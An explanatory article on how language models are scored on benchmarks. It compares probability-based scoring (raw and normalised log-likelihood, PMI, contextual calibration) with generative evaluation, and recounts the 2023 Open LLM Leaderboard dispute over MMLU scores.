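# Scoring language models by answer probabilities or by what they write: the limits of multiple-choice benchmarks and of generative evaluation

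## How an answer is scored from probabilities, and how a written answer is scored

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A chatbot writes by repeatedly picking a probable next piece, adding it to the text and running the network again. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right.

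Deciding whether an answer is right takes some care, because people can word a correct answer in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem. Its writers develop the LM Evaluation Harness, open-source software for running benchmarks. Ideally a program would recognise when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing, but the best programs for that job are the language models being tested. Multiple choice avoids the problem by fixing the possible answers in advance. The evaluator can then look up how probable each option is under the model and take the most probable one as the model's answer, without having the model write anything. Methods that work this way are forms of probability scoring. In generative evaluation, the model writes an answer, and a pattern-matching program,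 a person or a second model scores the text.

### From next-token probabilities to a score for a whole answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, and the full list of tokens it can produce is the model's vocabulary. Given some text, the model outputs one raw number (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one.

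The probability of a longer text follows by multiplication. If the tokenizer makes two tokens of "carbon dioxide", its probability is that of "carbon" after the question, times that of "dioxide" after the question and "carbon". Long products of small numbers soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so evaluators add logarithms instead. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the log-likelihood is

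$$\log P(a \mid q) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

A log-likelihood is the logarithm of a probability, so it is never above zero, and the more probable of two texts has the log-likelihood closer to zero.

Computing this number takes a single run of the network. The evaluator joins the question and answer, drops the final token and feeds in the rest. The network makes a prediction at every position, and the predictions at the last $m$ positions are the distributions the formula needs. The evaluator looks up the probability each one gives to the actual answer token and sums the logarithms, without sampling any tokens.

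Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\log P(a \mid q)\right)$$

A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on that text, and a probability of one half gives a perplexity of 2. A lower perplexity means the text was more predictable to the model. Researchers mostly compute it on large collections of text, summing the log probabilities over all documents and dividing by the total number of tokens, but the formula also works on a four-word answer.

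Some evaluators talk of picking the option with the lowest perplexity and others of picking the one with the highest average log-likelihood per token. These are the same rule. The exponential function always rises when its input rises, so the smallest perplexity belongs to the smallest value of $-\frac{1}{m}\log P(a \mid q)$, and removing the minus sign turns the smallest value into the largest:

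$$\arg\min_a \mathrm{PPL}(a \mid q) = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{m}\log P(a \mid q)$$

Picking the highest log-likelihood without dividing by $m$ is a different rule, and it can give a different answer.

### Two options, two winners

Suppose a question has an option X of two tokens and an option Y of four.

| Option | Token probabilities | Log-likelihood | Average per token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
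| X | 0.2, 0.5 | −2.30 | −1.15 | 3.16 |
| Y | 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | −2.43 | −0.61 | 1.84 |

X as a whole has a probability of 0.1 and Y about 0.088, so X scores higher on raw likelihood. Y scores much better on perplexity.

Y's tokens show why the two rules can disagree. Y's log-likelihood is −1.20 after the first token. The other three lower the total to −2.43, because each one multiplies the probability by a number below one. But they are fairly predictable, so they raise the average per token from −1.20 to −0.61. Raw likelihood therefore tends to favour short options, while perplexity can favour a long option whose ending is easy to guess from its beginning. The two rules agree when all options have the same number of tokens.

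One way to normalise an option's log-likelihood is to adjust it for length. Dividing by the number of tokens makes the result depend on how the tokenizer splits the words, so some evaluators divide by characters or bytes instead. Others correct for how common the wording is in general. No method seems to be best on every benchmark. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared four variants on 15 models. Dividing by characters gave the best accuracy for all 15 on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending to an everyday scene. On OpenBookQA, a set of school-science questions, the correction for common wordings did best for all 15.

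The *FAQ* for OpenCompass, an evaluation platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes joining each option to the question and computing the perplexity of the whole sequence. The question adds the same log-likelihood each time, but its tokens also count in the divisor, which can change the ranking. Suppose a 20-token question has a log-likelihood of −60. A one-token option with probability 0.5 gives a total of −60.69 over 21 tokens, a perplexity of 18.0. A four-token option with probability 0.3 at each step gives −64.82 over 24 tokens, a perplexity of 14.9. The longer option ranks higher because its perplexity is lower, although on its own it is worse by either rule (its perplexity is 3.33 against 2, its probability 0.008 against 0.5). Its tokens are easier to predict than the question's, and it has more of them to lower the average loss per token.

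### One question, scored three ways

An example is the question of which gas plants take in to make sugar, with the options oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen. The layouts here follow *Prompt Formats*, a page in the LM Evaluation Harness documentation.

In **option-text scoring** the prompt (the text that goes into the model) contains only the question:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
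Answer:
```

The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of " oxygen", " carbon dioxide", " nitrogen" and " hydrogen" as continuations of this prompt, normalises the scores if the benchmark requires it, and picks the option with the highest score. The model processes each option without the others in its input. Researchers also call this method the cloze formulation (CF) or "separation". Gu and colleagues trace it to the 2020 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-3, where the model did much better with it than with a list of lettered options.

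The format can't handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing without the rest of the list. It also gives no credit for other wordings of an option. If the option is "carbon dioxide" and the model puts most of its probability on "CO2", that probability doesn't count.

In **letter scoring** the prompt shows every option with a label:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
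A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. hydrogen
Answer:
```

Now the evaluator compares only the probabilities of " A", " B", " C" and " D" as the next token. This is also called the multiple-choice formulation (MCF) or first-token evaluation. Each candidate is one token long, so its perplexity is one divided by its probability, and the choice of normalisation no longer matters.

Spaces matter because most tokenizers treat "B" at the start of a line and "B" after a space as different tokens. Gu and colleagues therefore put a space before each label in the list, so that the label and the answer are the same token. OpenCompass rarely uses letter scoring because of this sensitivity. Letter scoring also ignores every token except the four letters. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* points out that a model can earn the point even when the most probable next token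 overall was an unrelated word, which it would have written if it could generate freely.

Option-text scoring and letter scoring can give very different results. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran both on 22 models without worked examples in the prompt. On HellaSwag, where blind guessing gives 25%, the models averaged 70.8% with option-text scoring and 34.4% with letter scoring. On OpenBookQA, they averaged 43.9% with option-text scoring and 73.5% with letter scoring. The researchers hypothesize that this happens because models are trained to continue text, and a HellaSwag item is a text to continue, whereas many exam questions make sense only next to their options.

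In **generative evaluation** the model has to write. A prompt might read:

```
Choose the best answer to the question below.
Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. hydrogen
End your response with "The best answer is" and the letter.
```

The model writes its answer, perhaps after some reasoning. A program then searches the text for the closing phrase, extracts the letter and checks whether it is B. A model that writes a good paragraph about CO2 but never names a letter gets zero. Biderman and colleagues warn that without the extraction code and the model's outputs, nobody can tell whether a low score comes from wrong answers or from answers in the wrong format.

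The evaluator can also leave out the options and compare the model's text with a reference answer, usually written by a person. To do this, the evaluator can check for an exact string match, count shared words (as in ROUGE), use a neural network trained on human ratings (as in COMET, for translations), or have a second language model judge whether the two texts mean the same thing.

### Base models, instruction-tuned models and few-shot prompts

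Which method is feasible depends a good deal on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to predict the next token, from very large amounts of text. An instruction-tuned model (or chat model) has had further training, on example conversations or human feedback, to follow requests and answer users. A base model may well respond to a bare question with another question, since many documents contain lists of questions.

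Evaluators get round this with few-shot prompts, which put a few solved examples in front of the real question:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Mars
B. Venus
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer: C

Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. hydrogen
Answer:
```

A one-shot prompt includes one solved example, and a zero-shot prompt includes none. The examples set up a pattern in which the natural next token is a letter, so the model is less likely to produce something else. They don't change the network's weights. Evaluators usually use five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The choice of examples also matters, so Gu and colleagues picked their five for each benchmark by hand and balanced the correct letters to avoid a prompt with, say, four As and one B.

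Few-shot prompts also partly make up for a scoring format that suits the task badly. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, models often scored lower in the worse format than in the better one, even with ten examples.

By early 2025, evaluators had generally moved to zero-shot prompts for instruction-tuned models, according to Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*.

### Why evaluators still read probabilities

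The most obvious reason to score from probabilities is that it takes less computation. Letter scoring takes one run of the network per question. Option-text scoring takes at most one run per option and often fewer, because the run that scores one option also gives the probability of every option that is a single token. In the plant question, the run that scores "carbon dioxide" also gives the probabilities of the three other gases, if each is one token. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may need hundreds of runs.

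Probability scoring also gives the same result each time, since it involves no sampling. Generative evaluations often pick tokens partly at random, so the score changes from run to run. Lambert reports results from three runs each of 14 models during the development of Olmo 3, an open model. The standard deviation was 0.22 points on MMLU and 1.48 on GPQA, a much smaller set of graduate-level science questions, so a one-point gap between two models on GPQA could easily be noise.

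Scoring by probabilities requires no parsing, so a search pattern cannot fail because the model phrased its answer unexpectedly. Lambert cites work in which a format mismatch reduced a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

The case for scoring from probabilities is stronger for base models, because scoring their written answers may measure very little. Gu and colleagues note that open-ended tasks, mathematics and coding tend to give less useful signals early in training, and for small base models at any stage. A model that can't yet write a usable answer may still give the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones, and that difference is enough to rank it against other models.

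Scoring by probabilities requires access to them. Many companies that sell models through an online interface disclose them only in part or not at all, so outside evaluators have to score the written text instead. Also, a model that ranks four given answers correctly has not shown that it would produce the right one without seeing the options, which is what most users need it to do.

*OpenCompass* (OpenCompass Team, 2026) describes perplexity-based methods as the general practice for base models and generation as the common one for chat models. Under the stricter rule in the platform's FAQ, base models are scored by perplexity on multiple-choice questions and by generation on everything else, while chat models are always scored by generation.

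### How common each format is

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) surveys 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. It examines construct validity, or whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. For each benchmark, 29 expert reviewers recorded how answers are collected and scored.

| | Used for at least part of the benchmark | Used exclusively |
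|---|---|---|
| **Answer format** | | |
| Free response | 46.4% | 17.8% |
| Multiple choice | 40.0% | 18.5% |
| Short free response (a few words) | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Other structured output, such as JSON | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| **Metric** | | |
| Exact match | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Soft match (partial credit) | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| A language model as judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

So multiple choice is common but not dominant, and exact match is used nearly everywhere. The reviewers also recorded whether a metric needs access to the model's internals, such as its logits, or only its outputs. Outputs were enough in 422 cases, while 32 required access to internals.

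Probably more than 32 of these papers used probability scoring. Reviewers judged papers by what the metric requires, and accuracy on lettered questions requires only a letter, which an evaluator can take from a written answer or from the probabilities. The survey also counts new benchmarks, so we can learn little from it about how often developers rerun old ones like MMLU on their base models.

The same reviewers found few-shot prompts in 79 benchmarks and no few-shot prompts in 214 others. Agreement between reviewers was moderate, with an average score of 0.52 on the 46 papers that two people coded independently, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

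## CommonsenseQA and COPA: correct answers that lose to other wordings

Option-text scoring can cost a model a point because it considers only the listed wordings. One question in CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday life, asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options include a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Anyone who sees the list picks the whirlpool bath. But a model given only the question spreads its probability over all possible continuations, and "bathtub" is a far more natural one. "Bathtub" isn't on the list, so the scoring ignores its probability. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and can easily end up with less probability than "puddle".

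Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used this question to explain what they call surface form competition. A surface form is one particular string of words for an idea. Probabilities add up to one, so any probability the model gives to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath". In their second example, the question is which North American nation has the most people. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but if the evaluator rewrites "USA" as "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 ranks "Canada" higher, though its knowledge of populations is the same. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that ranking options by raw likelihood underestimates what models can do.

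### Dividing by how common the wording is

Their remedy is the correction for common wordings that did best on OpenBookQA in the OLMES comparison. It starts from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable an answer becomes once the question is there:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(q, a) = \log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)}$$

The difficulty is $P(a)$, the probability of the answer with nothing before it. Training does not prepare GPT-2 or GPT-3 to estimate the probability of a phrase out of nowhere, and Holtzman and colleagues found that the estimates varied wildly. They therefore measured the answer after a short neutral prompt $d$ that only sets up the type of text. For CommonsenseQA it was "? the answer is:". The score is then a difference of two log-likelihoods, which they call domain-conditional PMI:

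$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a \mid d)$$

Here is the bath question with invented numbers:

| Option | After the question | After the neutral prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| whirlpool bath | 0.0004 | 0.00001 | 40 |
| puddle | 0.002 | 0.0008 | 2.5 |

The raw likelihood of "puddle" is five times that of "whirlpool bath". But adding the question multiplies the probability of "whirlpool bath" by 40 and that of "puddle" by only 2.5, so "whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

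The formula can correct for synonyms even though it doesn't include the probability of "bathtub". Suppose the model uses the words "whirlpool bath" in one of every hundred mentions of a bath, whatever text came before. Then $P(\text{whirlpool bath} \mid q)$ is 0.01 times the probability of a bath in any wording, and the same holds after the neutral prompt, so the 0.01 cancels when the first probability is divided by the second. In the invented example, a bath in any wording has a probability of 0.04 after the question, 20 times that of the puddle. The argument assumes that each wording's share is the same in both contexts, which can only be roughly true.

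The corrected score is an idea's probability after the question divided by its probability after the neutral prompt, so an idea scores lower if it is a common answer in general. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, describe this as a new competition, in which different questions compete for the same answer. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the right answer, "water", has a probability of 0.3 after the question and 0.05 after the neutral prompt, and that a wrong option, "plasma", has 0.01 and 0.001. The ratios are 6 and 10, so the correction picks "plasma", although the model gave "water" 30 times the probability after the question.

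### GPT-3 with and without the correction

Holtzman and colleagues compared the scoring rules on 13 datasets with every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3, without worked examples in the prompt. GPT-3's scores are now history, but they are still useful because the model and the questions stay the same across each row of the table, and only the scoring rule changes. These are accuracies in percent for the largest version, with 175 billion parameters:

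| Dataset | Guessing | Neutral prompt only | Raw likelihood | Average per token | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| COPA | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
| ARC Easy | about 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the same model can look barely better than guessing or fairly competent, depending on the scoring rule. The corrected score was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 test sets (some datasets have two). On HellaSwag, it was the worst of the three usual rules, almost 24 points behind the average per token.

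The column for the neutral prompt explains much of the pattern. It gives the accuracy of ignoring the question and picking the option with the most common wording. On OpenBookQA this rule is right 10.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the right answers there tend to have less common wordings than the wrong ones. Ruling out the option with the most common wording and guessing among the other three would score about 30%. So some of the correction's large gain on OpenBookQA probably comes from how the question writers phrased their options, whether or not synonyms were taking probability away from the right answers.

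On HellaSwag, the rule that ignores the question scores 43.5%, well above guessing. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the wrong endings, which GPT-2 wrote. Many of them are on topic but odd in themselves, so an ending's probability on its own is evidence of whether it is right, and the correction removes that evidence. Holtzman and colleagues give a similar explanation for ARC Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, where many of the right answers are stock textbook phrases.

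### COPA with the answer and the premise swapped

Better scores after a correction don't prove that competing wordings caused the bad ones. Holtzman and colleagues looked for a test without this competition and found one in COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects with two options each. One item begins "The bar closed because" and offers "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives "it was crowded" the higher probability, but the correct answer is "it was 3 AM", since bars usually close at a fixed hour.

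The researchers turned each item round. The option became the prompt and the premise became the text to score, with "so" in place of "because". The evaluator now compares how probable "the bar closed" is after "It was crowded so" and after "It was 3 AM so". Both comparisons score the same string, so no wording can take probability from another. The arithmetic of PMI links the two versions. By Bayes' rule,

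$$\frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)} = \frac{P(q \mid a)}{P(q)}$$

and $P(q)$ is the same for every option, so ranking options by PMI is the same as asking which option makes the premise most probable. In practice a model's probabilities don't obey the rule exactly, and "so" isn't a perfect inverse of "because".

On this item, the swap gives the right answer and makes the score unaffected by trivial rewording. In the original layout, "it was 3 AM" has a log-likelihood of about −16 and "it was 3:30 AM" about −20, so the first is roughly 55 times as probable, though both answers are equally good. After the swap, the premise has a log-likelihood of about −12 with either wording.

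Over the whole dataset the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest:

| GPT-3 size (parameters) | COPA, raw | COPA, corrected | COPA swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 68.4 | 74.4 | 68.4 |
| 6.7 billion | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.8 |
| 13 billion | 79.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 |
| 175 billion | 85.2 | 89.2 | 83.6 |

The swapped version has one column because its options share the same text, with one length and one neutral probability, so raw, averaged and corrected scores all pick the same option. This agreement is therefore not evidence that competing wordings cause the errors. If competing wordings were holding the raw scores down, removing the competition should raise them. Of the four GPT-3 models, only the one with 6.7 billion parameters had a higher raw score after the swap, by one point. Three of the four GPT-2 sizes improved, by one to four points. Holtzman and colleagues concluded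 that competition is the primary cause of the gap between raw and corrected scores, and attributed the swapped version's shortfall to its less natural phrasing. That may be right, but then the experiment cannot separate the effect of awkward phrasing from the benefit of removing the competition. The bar example shows that competition between wordings can affect the answer, but the table doesn't show how much of COPA's error it accounts for.

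### Contextual calibration

Earlier in 2021, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues had found a closely related problem in classification tasks, where every question has the same few labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews. In *Calibrate Before Use*, they gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples followed by a new review and compared the probabilities of the labels. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model and four examples, reordering the examples could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

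They traced the instability to three biases:

- **Majority label bias.** The model favours answers that are frequent in the prompt. On a fact-retrieval task with four examples, 50.2% of its predictions repeated one of the example answers, when only 24.7% should have.
- **Recency bias.** The model favours answers near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.
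- **Common token bias.** The model favours words that are frequent in its training text. On a balanced task of sorting texts into 14 topics, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

Together these biases mostly shift the probabilities in one direction. With one sentiment prompt, the model called too many reviews positive, but raising the probability required for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. The probabilities therefore ranked the reviews nearly correctly from negative to positive.

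Contextual calibration estimates the shift without any labelled data. The evaluator keeps the whole prompt, examples included, and puts a placeholder such as "N/A" where the new review should be. An unbiased model would give both labels 50%. With one prompt of two examples, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The evaluator then divides each label's probability by what the placeholder produced:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid \text{examples}, x)}{P(y \mid \text{examples}, \text{N/A})}$$

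In an invented example, a model assigns a review 60% "Positive" and 40% "Negative". Dividing each probability by the label's probability without the review gives scores of 0.97 and 1.05, so the label becomes "Negative" because the review lowered the probability of "Positive".

The gains varied widely. On AG News, which involves sorting news articles by topic, the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model without examples rose from 43.9% to 73.9%. On fact retrieval with four examples, the same model went from 62.0% to 61.8%.

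The calibration formula and the mutual-information correction both divide by a probability measured without the question. Calibration keeps the few-shot examples in the prompt for that measurement, so it can remove biases that come from the examples. The mutual-information correction of Holtzman and colleagues uses a neutral prompt with no examples, and its denominator mainly captures how common a wording is. It also suits tasks whose options change from question to question. On the five tasks where both groups reported zero-shot results for the largest GPT-3, the mutual-information correction scored higher on four, three of them by less than two points.

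Later work has mostly criticized the placeholder. It is hard to find a text with no content, because the rest of the prompt can give it meaning. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that in tasks about whether one sentence follows from another, putting "N/A" in both slots biases the model towards "entailment", probably because the two slots then contain the same text. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) had replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's own texts, but *Batch Calibration* found failures with that approach too. The bias can also vary from one input to the next, and *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that estimating it separately for every input can take too much computation.

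### Four normalisations on 15 models

Evaluators also correct for length, and this may overlap with the correction for how probable an answer is in general. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that dividing by the number of tokens works partly because tokenizers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency. If each token is about equally rare, a phrase's length is a crude estimate of how improbable it is in general.

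The most systematic comparison is the one Gu and colleagues ran for OLMES. They tested four scores: the raw log-likelihood, the log-likelihood divided by the number of tokens, the log-likelihood divided by the number of characters, and PMI with "Answer:" as the neutral prompt. The table gives each score's average accuracy over the 15 models, and the last column counts the models for which it did best.

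| Dataset | None | Token | Character | PMI | Best variant, by number of models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.0 | 44.2 | 42.5 | 54.1 | PMI 15 |
| ARC Challenge | 43.7 | 46.4 | 47.3 | 49.0 | PMI 10, character 5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.6 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 68.4 | PMI 8, character 5, token 1, none 1 |
| MMLU | 39.5 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 42.2 | PMI 8, character 7 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 | 61.2 | character 15 |
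| ARC Easy | 77.0 | 76.5 | 78.7 | 70.0 | character 13, token 1, none 1 |
| Social IQa | 51.5 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 53.0 | character 13, token 1, PMI 1 |
| PIQA | 76.8 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 64.1 | character 7, token 7, none 1 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.8 | 70.5 | none 7, character 7, PMI 1 |

(Social IQa asks about social situations, PIQA about physical ones, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.)

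The pattern from GPT-3 also appears in newer models. PMI is far ahead on OpenBookQA, far behind on PIQA and HellaSwag, and close to the others on MMLU. The averages for tokens and characters differ by at most 2.3 points.

Normalisation can improve a score for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In BoolQ the options "yes" and "no" are each a single token, but dividing their log-likelihoods by the number of characters favours "yes", because log-likelihoods are negative and dividing by three instead of two brings them closer to zero. Gu and colleagues therefore chose no normalisation for BoolQ, even though dividing by characters gave some models a better score. They also chose none for WinoGrande, a tenth dataset, because every variant gives the same result there. Its two options go into the prompt and the evaluator scores the same ending after each, much as in the swapped COPA.

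PMI's advantage also seems to shrink as models improve. On MMLU, PMI was best only for the weaker models, while dividing by characters was best for all five of the strongest. The choice of scoring method can therefore change how models rank. On CommonsenseQA, Llama 2 7B scored higher than its successor, Llama 3 8B, with PMI (74.2% to 69.9%) but lower when dividing by characters (72.7% to 74.2%).

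OLMES fixes one normalization per dataset: PMI for OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge and CommonsenseQA, none for BoolQ and WinoGrande, and per-character normalization for the rest. Averaged over the 15 models, scores are at most about one point lower than when the best normalization is picked for each model afterwards, but Llama 3 8B loses 4.3 points on CommonsenseQA. PMI needs extra computation for the neutral prompt, and Gu and colleagues used it only where they saw a strong reason to.

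### More probability on the listed options, lower accuracy

If unlisted wordings lower scores, then moving their probability to the listed options should raise scores. To test this, Wiegreffe and colleagues added up the probability a model gives to all the listed options, which they call the probability mass on answer choices. Unlisted synonyms can account for at most the remaining probability.

This gives a simple condition under which competition cannot have changed an answer. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The listed options hold 0.90 and everything else 0.10. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the puddle would reach only 0.45 and still lose. In general,

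$$1 - \sum_{a} P(a \mid q) < P(a_{\text{first}} \mid q) - P(a_{\text{second}} \mid q)$$

guarantees that the top option would stay on top.

The researchers raised the mass in two ways, by adding worked examples and by showing the options in the prompt. For the second they used either a plain list, with the model still scored on the option's text, or letters, with the model scored on the letter. They tested six models on CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and part of MMLU. Here are three of the models on CommonsenseQA with eight examples, all figures in percent:

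| Model | Prompt | Probability on listed options | Accuracy | Accuracy with PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B (base) | question only | 8.7 | 64.0 | 64.4 |
| | plain list | 86.0 | 35.4 | 22.0 |
| | letters | 98.9 | 20.8 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3 davinci (base) | question only | 12.0 | 71.3 | 73.7 |
| | plain list | 87.6 | 57.3 | 33.7 |
| | letters | 99.4 | 53.7 | 27.5 |
| text-davinci-003 (instruction-tuned) | question only | 21.0 | 77.4 | 80.8 |
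| | plain list | 94.1 | 82.0 | 79.0 |
| | letters | 99.9 | 81.8 | 78.0 |

OPT 30B, a base model from Meta, scored no better than guessing when it put almost all its probability on the listed letters, but got 64% right when it gave the listed options less than a tenth of its probability. The instruction-tuned model was more accurate when it put more probability on the listed options. The models differed just as much on MMLU, where the correlation between this probability and accuracy was −0.84 for OPT 30B and 0.98 for text-davinci-003 (1 means that the two always rise together).

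A separate measurement suggests why the probability mass on the answer options is a poor guide to accuracy. On MMLU without examples, showing the options raised the mass from zero to 67% on average, even when the prompt left out the question. Adding the question raised the mass by only three more percentage points but accuracy by almost twelve. Listing the options can show the model which strings to use without helping it choose among them.

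Showing the options changes the task as well as the probability mass on them, because the model now has to read a list and refer back to it. A weak base model may fail at that for reasons unrelated to synonyms, so the drop in OPT's accuracy does not show that its question-only scores were free of competition. The guarantee above almost never holds for question-only prompts. For GPT-3 davinci on OpenBookQA, it held for fewer than 1% of questions, so synonyms could have changed nearly any answer. Whether they did is unknown, since finding out would require a full list of synonyms for every option. The experiment does show that a prompt is not a better test of what a model knows just because it gets the model to put more probability on the listed wordings.

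When the prompt contained only the question, PMI usually helped. On OpenBookQA without examples, it raised GPT-3 davinci's accuracy from 33.6% to 57.8%, close to what Holtzman and colleagues had found. When the prompt also showed the options, PMI cut the same model's CommonsenseQA accuracy almost in half. This makes sense, because a model can copy a rare phrase from a list about as easily as a common one, so there is little rarity to correct for and dividing by the neutral probability favours the rarest option. Wiegreffe and colleagues also tried including the options in the neutral prompt, which lowered accuracy further. They recommend leaving out the options and using PMI for base models, and showing lettered options without PMI for instruction-tuned models.

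### Normalisation since 2025

Researchers still use these methods, mainly for base models and small models, and have not settled on one. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows the OLMES assignment of variants to datasets. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) treats normalisation as one of three choices an evaluator of base models has to make, along with question layout and the metric. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) tested very small models and found that normalising by characters often worked better than normalising by tokens on HellaSwag and PIQA, but that some fine-tuned models did better with tokens. In *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, dividing by bytes unexpectedly lowered most models' scores on tasks whose options differed slightly in length.

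*Under the Influence* (2026) argues that length normalisation replaces one length bias with another that depends on the tokenizer. The study scores pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its tokenizer splits "himself" into two tokens and keeps the other reflexive pronouns as one, so under raw likelihood a model can reject a wrong "himself" merely because it is longer. Dividing by length instead favoured the longer sentence. Words like "ever" need an earlier word such as "no", which makes the grammatical sentence longer, and a model passed the test only because of that extra length. The study therefore uses raw likelihood as its main score and also reports the normalised scores.

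The choice of scoring rule matters most when a model only weakly prefers one option. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) tested models that were hard to tell from random guessers, and found that three scoring rules picked the same option only 58.0% of the time in one set of results and 63.4% in another. The researchers chose PMI for the main results in advance, which kept them from trying all three rules and reporting the best score.

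## MMLU in 2023: one test, three scores

The choice of scoring method became a public dispute in 2023 over the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The leaderboard was meant to compare openly available models under identical conditions. It ran each model through the LM Evaluation Harness and displayed scores on four benchmarks, including MMLU. According to the news report *Falcon Ascends*, Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, narrowly beat Meta's LLaMA to first place.

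The leaderboard's MMLU score for LLaMA was far below the one in Meta's own paper. Analytics India Magazine reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy raised concerns about the ranking, and that Yao Fu, of the Allen Institute, reran MMLU and got a better result for LLaMA than for Falcon. In the forum thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a user quoted scores from Fu's code of about 63% for LLaMA-65B (65 billion parameters) and 49% for Falcon-40B. The leaderboard team objected that Fu's code had the models write their answers, while the original MMLU code compares probabilities.

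Hugging Face then ran eight models through three different programs for scoring MMLU.

### Three programs for the same questions

The programs were the original code from MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley, Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, a suite of benchmarks), and the January 2023 version of the harness, which had produced the leaderboard's first numbers. All three put five solved examples in the prompt. Hugging Face's example is a question about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation, with four full sentences as options.

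| | Original code | HELM | Harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line naming the subject | yes | yes | no |
| Word before the question | none | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Word before the options | none | none | "Choices:" |
| What the evaluator looks at | probabilities of A, B, C and D | the letter the model produces | probability of each letter followed by its option's full text |

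The original code uses letter scoring. HELM takes the model's most probable next token and checks whether it is the right letter, which makes it a generative evaluation with a very short answer. The old harness mixed letter scoring and option-text scoring. It showed the model all the options but computed the log-likelihood of a whole answer, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch". Biderman and colleagues call this method "Hybrid" and describe it slightly differently, as scoring the option's text instead of its letter.

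Hugging Face's illustration of the difference is a model whose most probable next token is "Zygote", a word that has nothing to do with the options. Suppose (with invented numbers) that "Zygote" has a probability of 0.30, that A is the right answer, and that C and D are far behind:

| Option | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the option's text | Probability of each text token | Log-likelihood of letter and text |
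|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 0.20 | 14 | 0.93 | −2.63 |
| B | 0.12 | 6 | 0.93 | −2.56 |

The original code marks the model correct because A is the most probable of the four letters. HELM marks it wrong because the model would have written "Zygote". The old harness picks B, whose text is shorter. Dividing each answer's score by its number of tokens would put A first again, but Hugging Face describes that division as optional.

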